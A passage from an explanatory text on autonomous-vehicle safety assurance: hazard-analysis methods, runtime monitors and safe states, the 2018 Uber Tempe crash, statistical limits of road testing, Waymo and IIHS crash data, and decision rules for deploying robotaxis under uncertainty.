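FMEA also requires a fairly detailed design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, recommends starting earlier, with HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In a HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "part of" to each function. For a detector, "part of" means that it picks up only part of an object. That guideword might have helped someone anticipate the case of the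 articulated bus, whose back half a robotaxi ignored. SACE suggests extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible".

Fault trees and FMEA mainly find failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also covers accidents in which every part does its job. The engineers first draw who or what controls the taxi, which commands each controller gives and what feedback it gets. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake, these are:

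- The taxi does not brake when a pedestrian steps out.
- It brakes hard for nothing, with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon.

A robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe fits the last of these. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit her. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over to the side of the road with her trapped underneath. An STPA team could have foreseen at least the general problem by asking when it is unsafe for a stopped taxi to move off, though the company tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it can leave a team with a long list of unsafe commands and no guide to which ones matter most.

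Under ISO 21448, engineers also sort situations into four groups: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. A child hidden by a van is known and unsafe until the engineers change the design, for instance by making taxis slow down near vans, and show that the change works. Engineers search for unknown and unsafe situations through test drives and simulation. In a possible example from Koopman and Widen, the detector might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person if few people in the training data wear yellow. The weakness of the sorting is that engineers can't tell directly how many unknown situations are left.

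Companies combine these methods. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used qualitative and statistical methods for its first system that lets the driver stop watching the road in some conditions. The framework covers hardware and software faults, performance limits and gaps in the specification.

### Integrity levels and learned components

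Stricter development, with more reviews and tests, tends to catch more of the mistakes in ordinary software. It helps less with a pedestrian detector, which has no complete specification to check against. The detector's code mostly multiplies and adds, so it may be short and free of mistakes, while the errors lie in millions of learned numbers that no reviewer can check one by one. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much either. Processing a single street photograph can run nearly every line, so developers could reach full coverage without testing one picture of a wheelchair user.

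Failure rates are also harder to interpret for a trained detector than for a relay, whose failure rate is fairly stable under given conditions. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in June might miss 1 in 100 in December, when it gets dark earlier and people wear black coats. ISO 26262 allows developers to build an ASIL D function from two independent parts that each meet a lower level, but two networks trained on the same street scenes are likely to miss the same people.

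Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for an AI component, check whether the data are good and complete enough, and design the surrounding system to limit the effects of the component's errors. They then test the component and use the results as evidence in a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no failure rate for AI components.

SACE covers the whole vehicle and concentrates on its decisions. The engineers first describe the operating domain in enough detail. Hawkins and colleagues warn that for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. The engineers then find each point where the vehicle must choose, and compare what is really there with what the vehicle's software registers. For the taxi approaching the van, part of the analysis might look like this:

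| Pedestrian in the road? | Does the taxi register one? | What the taxi does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Pedestrian probably safe, some risk from behind |
| Yes | No | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes hard | Risk of a collision from behind |
| No | No | Keeps its speed | Safe |

In the top row, the taxi hits someone even though the detector works, so a better detector would not help. The bottom row can mislead because the taxi may correctly detect an empty road one second before a child runs out. To find this hazard, the engineers have to add "space where someone could be hidden" as a separate condition.

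Developers use the hazardous cases to write requirements for the behaviour of the whole vehicle. They then break these down for each part, looking for new failures each time they add detail to the design. For learned components, Hawkins and colleagues refer developers to AMLAS, a companion method. Version 1.1 of SACE, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so a company using it must supply its own acceptance rule.

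### Hazards nobody listed

Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can list enough hazards before release, whichever method they use. Hazards on public roads may be heavy-tailed, with a great many that are each very rare but together add up to a substantial risk. ISO 21448 allows for improvements after release, but it is still based on the assumption that the risk is reasonable from the first day.

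Fixing hazards as they appear works less well when each kind is rare. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 dangerous surprises a year. If these come from 10 kinds of situation that each occur 100 times a year, the engineers will see all 10 within weeks and can fix them. If they come from 10,000 kinds that each occur once every ten years on average, the fleet will meet about 950 kinds in its first year. Even if the engineers fix all of these perfectly, the second year will bring about 905 surprises. After ten years, more than a third of the kinds will still be undiscovered.

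Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare hazards is. Koopman and Widen say it might not be possible to find enough hazards in advance, but they think existing methods of hazard analysis are still useful.

Engineers can list the losses instead of their causes. A taxi can hit a pedestrian for countless reasons, but "serious injury to a pedestrian" is one category. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, argue that a list of losses can be complete because it can include a category for everything else. This solves the problem of incomplete requirements, but engineers still have to estimate how often each loss will happen, and an estimate based on known situations leaves out the unknown ones. They therefore need precautions that work even when they have not foreseen the exact cause.

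### Driving more slowly in fewer places

The simplest precaution is a safety margin, which for the hidden pedestrian mostly means driving more slowly. If a taxi travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes with deceleration *a*, it stops in a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The taxi reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

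| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | Stops in time |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | 4 mph |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 18 mph |
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | 26 mph |

When two taxis brake for the same hazard, one that was doing 30 mph is still doing 26 mph at the point where one that was doing 20 mph has almost stopped. With the same reaction time and braking, the Waymo car in Santa Monica would have stopped just short of the point of impact if it had been doing 16 mph instead of 17. The real figures may differ, but a braking car needs very little distance to slow from 6 mph to a stop.

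Slower driving has drawbacks. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), which analyses the same hazard, notes that slow automated cars can disrupt traffic and annoy other road users. Human drivers make the same trade-off, usually without thinking about it. *Automated Driving Safety* observes that even safe drivers balance the risk of a hidden pedestrian against the speed of the traffic, and proposes deriving the decision from accident statistics instead.

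The company can also narrow the operating domain, for example by keeping taxis off school streets at drop-off time. Hawkins and colleagues describe a temporary version, the reduced operating domain, for use after something has gone wrong. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might take its passengers somewhere safe at a speed low enough for its short-range sensors to be sufficient.

A limit only helps if the vehicle can detect when it has been reached. A car may have no instrument that measures rainfall properly, so its engineers might use the automatic wipers' sensor instead. Readings arrive late and contain errors, so the engineers should make the working limit stricter than the real one. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. The vehicle should also wait before it resumes normal operation, or it may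 switch in and out of normal operation as the wind rises and falls.

### Back-up parts and a monitor

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do a job. Two identical cameras protect against a broken camera but not against low sun, which dazzles both. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want redundant parts to be diverse, such as different kinds of sensor, or software that separate teams wrote from different specifications. They add that real diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. Even diverse sensors can't detect the hidden pedestrian while the van blocks the view of cameras, lidar and radar alike. They help once part of the person is visible, but until then the taxi mostly has to rely on its low speed.

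The engineers can also add a monitor, a simple program that can override the complex main software. The main software may compare thousands of possible paths past the van, but the monitor only checks whether the chosen path breaks a rule, such as a limit of 20 mph within two metres of a parked van. Because the monitor is so small, engineers can test it very thoroughly, or even prove mathematically that it applies the rule. They can therefore build it to a high integrity level even though the software it checks is largely learned.

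Choosing the rule is the difficult part. If the monitor overrules the main software only when the detector reports a pedestrian, it will miss everyone the detector misses. A rule about vans is better because it applies before anyone is visible, though something still has to recognise the van. Setting thresholds also takes judgement. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested an architecture for handling this kind of insufficiency in scenarios that included pedestrians near the car's lane. Its risk threshold was 0.25, which approximated the experimenter's own feeling of what was unreasonable.

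### When stopping is dangerous

If the monitor rejects every path, or the taxi is outside its domain, the taxi needs a safe state to fall back on. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, and for a car it usually means standing still. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of such states because it can fail in different ways. A taxi with one failed camera might be able to drive to its depot, while one that has lost its steering may only be able to stop in its lane.

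Some systems have a fairly good safe state, but others, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and wait for commands. An insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records can keep the dose constant until a nurse intervenes, but this becomes dangerous if the patient's blood sugar rises in the meantime.

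Stopping a robotaxi can itself cause harm, because the car behind may hit it or it may delay emergency crews, as robotaxis did in San Francisco. The robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian was pulling over, which is normally sensible after a crash. A fleet can also stop all at once. Koopman and Widen report many mass strandings, including one attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. They ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications just when emergency crews needed the roads.

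Koopman and Widen don't think developers can analyse every such effect on the rest of the city, so they propose simple rules. For example, a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates, and it should avoid a road where another robotaxi is stuck.

### From injury limits to a speed limit

A fixed speed limit, such as 20 mph near parked vans, will be too slow on some streets and too fast on others. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that sets its own driving limits as it drives. The developers start with maximum rates for accidents, injuries and deaths. The car combines these with statistics on how often dangerous events happen, its current abilities, the road conditions and the likely reactions of other people.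 It then restricts its driving to keep the expected harm within those rates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company allows the van hazard to cause one serious injury per 100 million miles. On a busy street, someone steps out 10 metres ahead of a taxi once per million miles, so at most 1 in 100 of these events may end in serious injury. Suppose also that the chance of serious injury is 30% at an impact speed of 26 mph, 10% at 18 mph and 0.5% at 4 mph. Given the stopping distances above, the taxi may drive at 20 mph but not at 25. On a quiet street, where someone steps out only once per 20 million miles, 1 in 5 events may end in serious injury, so the taxi may drive at 25 mph but not at 30.

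Gyllenhammar and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian and a car following the automated car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a collision from behind. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a 2025 poster that presents what seems to be an earlier version of the framework, reports that without a following car the automated car could brake harder and so avoid jaywalkers more effectively. In the invented example, suppose a close follower limits the taxi's braking to 4 metres per second squared. A taxi travelling at 20 mph would now hit the pedestrian at 13 mph. To be able to stop in time, it would already have to be travelling at about 15 mph when it began to brake.

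In the 2026 simulation, setting separate limits for several levels of injury also improved safety. This makes sense because a single limit on collisions would count a 4 mph bump the same as a 26 mph impact. Developers can also use the approach in reverse. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) suggests choosing a speed, 70 km/h in its example, and improving the car until it is safe enough at that speed.

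The framework's main weakness is its dependence on good estimates. If people step out ten times as often as assumed, the resulting speed limit will be too high. The car must also monitor how well its own sensors are working, and Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren say it is an open research question how to build a perception system that uses machine learning and reports this reliably. They also say that researchers still have to extend the approach to all kinds of loss and find out whether it scales to a complete driving system.

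### A human as the last safeguard

Many developers rely on a person to step in when everything else fails. Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons why this often works badly. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skill without practice. The machine also tends to hand over control in the most difficult situations. In experiments, drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again after taking control, and a car at 30 mph covers about 470 metres in that time. An operator who misunderstands what the machine is doing may also override it when it is right.

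A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how much can depend on that person. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigation agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

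The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, the speed limit on that road, a car travels about 113 metres in that time and needs only 39 metres to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. But the software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the label several times. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Herzberg was about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and according to the NTSB report that Fortune (2019) quotes, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

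Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It was then too late to stop, but immediate hard braking from 45 mph could still have reduced the impact speed to about 32 mph. Instead, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent sudden braking for false alarms.

The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. This left the operator as the only safeguard. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and a manager had warned colleagues about the test programme days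 before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little effort to keep them from becoming complacent, and linked all three to an inadequate safety culture. The team running the tests in Arizona had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

FMEA would probably have missed the main problem, because no part broke. Almost any analysis that included where people actually cross roads would have found it. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Among other things, the board recommended that NHTSA require companies that test such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment.

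## Judging how much test evidence is enough

Even if the taxi company has designed against every hazard its engineers could find, it needs evidence that the taxis are as safe as its chosen rule requires. The most direct way to get that evidence is to drive the taxis and count deaths.

### The rule of three

If fatal crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is exp(−*rn*), where exp is the exponential function. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate that makes this chance 5%. At that rate, *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three: after *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

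To show that the taxis kill fewer than 1.2 people per 100 million miles, the company needs about 250 million miles without a death, which would take the 500 taxis ten years. If there is one death, it needs 395 million miles, which would take nearly 16 years, and if there are two, it needs 525 million.

A self-driving taxi fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail a test that requires 250 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

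In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with an older rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and cause about 96 deaths, before developers could measure its death rate to within 20%. By their method, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles before developers could show that it was safer. They concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release.

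Butler and Finelli, computer scientists at NASA, had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in 1993. They showed that no practical amount of testing could establish a failure rate of one failure in a billion hours. Establishing that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure by the rule of three, or 2,400 years for the example fleet. Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which also takes an impractical amount of testing.

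In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini put the limit another way, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for some length of time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. They doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical proofs or experience with similar programs, could close so large a gap.

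Driverless cars have an easier safety target than aircraft software. At an average of 20 mph, human driving causes about one death per 4 million hours, so a large robotaxi company can eventually drive enough to measure its own death rate against that, while an aircraft maker can't collect enough hours to check its software's target. But the robotaxi company wants an answer before it releases the taxis, and most of the miles come afterwards.

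### Milder crashes, staged tests and simulation

Injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. To show that they do better, the taxis would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury, which would take two months.

The company must then assume that deaths fall by the same percentage as injuries. This is plausible if the same mistakes cause both, but it could be wrong. Human drivers cause about one death for every 64 reported injuries. Suppose the taxis cause 80% fewer injuries, about 15 per 100 million miles, but one death for every 10 injuries, because their rare mistakes happen at high speed. They would then cause 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, 25% more than human drivers.

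The company can also stage dangerous situations on a test track. In the previous section's invented example, someone steps out 10 metres ahead of a taxi once per million miles on a busy street. If the engineers stage this 300 times with a dummy and the taxi never hits it hard enough to cause a serious injury, then by the rule of three the chance of serious injury is at most 1% per event. The hazard would then cause at most one serious injury per 100 million miles. Showing this on the road would take 300 million miles.

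This saving depends on the staged events varying as real ones do, because 300 identical trials on a sunny afternoon provide little evidence about a wet night. It also depends on an accurate estimate of how often people step out. If they step out three times as often as estimated, the bound triples. Even if both assumptions hold, the result covers only this hazard.

Simulation is cheaper still, and engineers can safely repeat crashes that would kill people on a track. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation is only useful if the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones. Reconstructed human crashes also leave out mistakes that software might make but people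 rarely do, such as losing track of the back half of an articulated bus.

### Adding what the engineers already believe

The rule of three uses only the taxis' mileage and the number of deaths, and leaves out everything else the company knows about them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The rule doesn't give the probability that the taxis are safe.

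Bayesian inference gives a probability that the taxis are safe by combining the road record with how confident the engineers were beforehand. A full calculation needs a prior probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is below this value". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the set of prior probabilities that leads to the least confidence in safety among all those that fit the statement.

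Suppose design reviews and staged tests make the company 80% confident that its taxis are at most a tenth as dangerous as human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is an 80% chance that they are exactly a tenth as dangerous and a 20% chance that they are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Of 100 companies in this position, we would expect 80 to have safe fleets and 20 to have dangerous ones. After each fleet has driven 144 million miles, about 67 of the safe fleets and 3.5 of the dangerous ones will have had no deaths. About 95% of the fleets without a death are therefore safe, so a company with a death-free record can be 95% confident in its own fleet. Reaching that confidence takes a little under six years instead of ten.

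The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Starting confidence that the taxis are at most a tenth as dangerous as human drivers | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous | Years for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 10.9 |
| 80% | 144 million | 5.8 |
| 90% | 69 million | 2.8 |
| 94% | 18 million | 0.7 |

A team that wants to release its taxis has a motive to choose 94%. The method makes this easier to spot because the team must state and defend its confidence, but the arithmetic can't show whether the team chose the number honestly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. But one of the method's developers wrote in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard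 to prove even with this approach.

If one of the 144-million-mile fleets had a single death, its company could be at most about 65% confident that the fleet was safe, which is less than it started with. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where one failure makes another more likely, and finds that consecutive failures require more extra testing than scattered ones.

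### How updates weaken old evidence

All these calculations assume the taxis stay the same, but developers change the software often. If the company releases an update every month, each version drives about 2 million miles. If we count only those miles, the upper bound after a month without a death is 144 deaths per 100 million miles, 120 times the human rate.

Miles driven on earlier versions of the software are still some evidence about the current one, because most of the software carries over and most updates are probably improvements, but an update can also add a fault. If each monthly update had a 1% chance of adding a serious fault, the chance of at least one over the ten years needed for the rule of three would be 70%. Engineers can rerun their staged and simulated tests on every version, but they can't repeat the road miles.

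Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because, it says, smaller groups would give less statistical power. It checks each new release separately before approving it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the current version, and Waymo has recalled its software more than once.

### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 220 million miles driven with no human driver through March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A later update covers 271.3 million miles through June and puts the reduction at 95%, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three crashes, chance variation alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. There were also 82% fewer crashes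 causing any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can check the results. It takes crash rates for human drivers from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in one, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing a robotaxi fleet's crashes by its mileage also gives a rate of vehicles involved, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

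Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from several driverless car operators with a national sample of human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the driverless cars were carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. This is a good reply, but it concerns how often the cars crash, while Jang measured how often a crash hurts someone.

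### The insurance institute's study

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas.

Much of the work was cleaning the data. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of a car when entering a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all the robotaxi companies. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that were not on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that were not described in enough detail. This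 left 736.

The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until all three agreed. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted both answers. Of these crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
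|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on two crashes. In San Francisco, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 58% below the human rate, if that rate is treated as exact.

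Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. As a check, they searched the federal records for mentions of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, which suggests that the sorting was sensible.

The study also bears on Koopman's worry that robotaxis might brake for no visible reason and get hit from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though the confidence interval narrowly includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

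Human benchmarks can differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's rates are also higher in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only by about as much as its correction for unreported injuries would add. The rest of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its rate towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice of area seems fairer, although the IIHS study is independent. Both find far fewer injury crashes than their human benchmarks, by 76% and 90% respectively.

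### The dispute over deaths

By early October 2026, news reports had linked Waymo's driverless cars to three fatal crashes, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo in stationary traffic. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then ran him over and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

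The count may have risen since, because a driver who hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. That gives 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human rate of 1.2 is well inside this interval, but it is the wrong comparison because it counts people killed, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes on the ordinary streets of their four urban areas, which is 2.2 per 100 million miles. The result depends a great deal on the benchmark:

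| Human benchmark | Number expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, nationally | 3.3 | 37% |
| 2.2 drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, in the IIHS areas | 6.0 | 6% |
| The same, without crashes involving alcohol | 3.5 | 32% |

The last row is a rough estimate that uses Kalra and Paddock's figure that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes and does not account for the miles that drunk drivers cover. Even the middle row just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

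In 2024, when Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* called the company's claims to be saving lives "hype". He estimated that Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death to match the average human driver, which would take about 20 years at its 2024 pace. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover that distance in under a year and a half. Koopman's statistical point has held up better than his timeline, since Waymo's record is not death-free and the comparison with human drivers is still unsettled.

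Koopman also objected that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. An insurance study partly addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The objection about drunk drivers is harder to address because nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

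Counting every crash, whoever was at fault, avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that a car helps cause by driving oddly, even when another driver is blamed. If only crashes that were Waymo's fault counted, the total would be zero, and the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human figures would then also have to leave out drivers who weren't at fault. If human drivers were at fault in half of the fatal crashes they were involved in, they would cause about three on average over this distance, and the chance of causing none would be 5%.

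Waymo's comparison with human drivers misses crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025. A Waymo that was not meant to use freeways stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo leaves such crashes out because police data on human drivers leave them out too. That makes the comparison consistent, but the figures won't show whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do.

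The strongest argument that Waymo is saving lives is the 95% drop in serious and fatal crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have had six fatal crashes, so a 95% drop in those alone would have left 0.3, but Waymo had two. Waymo's figures by city suggest that these two are among its three serious or fatal crashes, whereas only about one in ten such crashes is fatal for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, and other drivers apparently caused both deaths. Waymo's cars still seem more likely than not to be involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

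The fictional company can't simply rely on Waymo's safety record, because its software, sensors and streets differ from Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities. After a first year without a death, the upper bound on the company's death rate would be 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

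## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

A company that cannot show how dangerous its driverless taxis are still has to decide whether to deploy them. Suppose it could expand from 500 taxis to 20,000, which would drive a billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause 12 deaths over those miles. The larger fleet would run new software, which the engineers think would either halve the human death rate or, if it has a hidden defect, raise it to five times as high. The company can release all the taxis, hold them all back, or release 2,000, which would cover a tenth of the miles while people drove the rest.

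| Choice for the first year | Deaths if the software is good | Deaths if it is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Release all the taxis | 6 | 60 |
| Hold them all back | 12 | 12 |
| Release a tenth | 11.4 | 16.8 |

In the bottom row, human drivers cover nine-tenths of the miles and cause 10.8 deaths. The taxis add 0.6 deaths if the software is good and 6 if it is defective.

### Three rules that disagree

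The usual rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the deaths in each case by its probability and adding the results. If the chance of a defect is 10%, full release gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the 12 from holding. Full release has fewer expected deaths than holding whenever the chance of a defect is below 1 in 9. The limited release never has the fewest, because it is a blend of the other two choices and its expected deaths always lie between theirs.

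The company can't apply the rule without a probability, and it may not have one it can trust. If one engineer puts the chance of a defect at 5% and another puts it at 30%, the expected deaths from full release are 8.7 by the first estimate and 22.2 by the second. Under the rule, the first engineer would release the system and the second would hold it.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, uses no probabilities. The company compares the worst outcome of each choice (60, 12 and 16.8 deaths) and chooses to hold because its worst outcome is the least bad. But the rule would require the same choice even if the chance of a defect were one in a million, when holding would almost certainly lead to six avoidable deaths a year.

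The minimax regret rule also needs no probabilities. For each case, the company works out how many more deaths each choice would cause than the best choice for that case. This difference is the choice's regret. The company then picks the choice whose largest regret across all cases is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if good | Regret if defective | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all the taxis | 0 | 48 | 48 |
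| Hold them all back | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Release a tenth | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Under this rule, the limited release is narrowly better. Holding would have the smaller regret if the defect made the taxis more than six times as dangerous as human drivers. If the company could choose any fleet size, the best choice under the rule would be a fleet that drives a ninth of the miles, where both regrets are 5.3.

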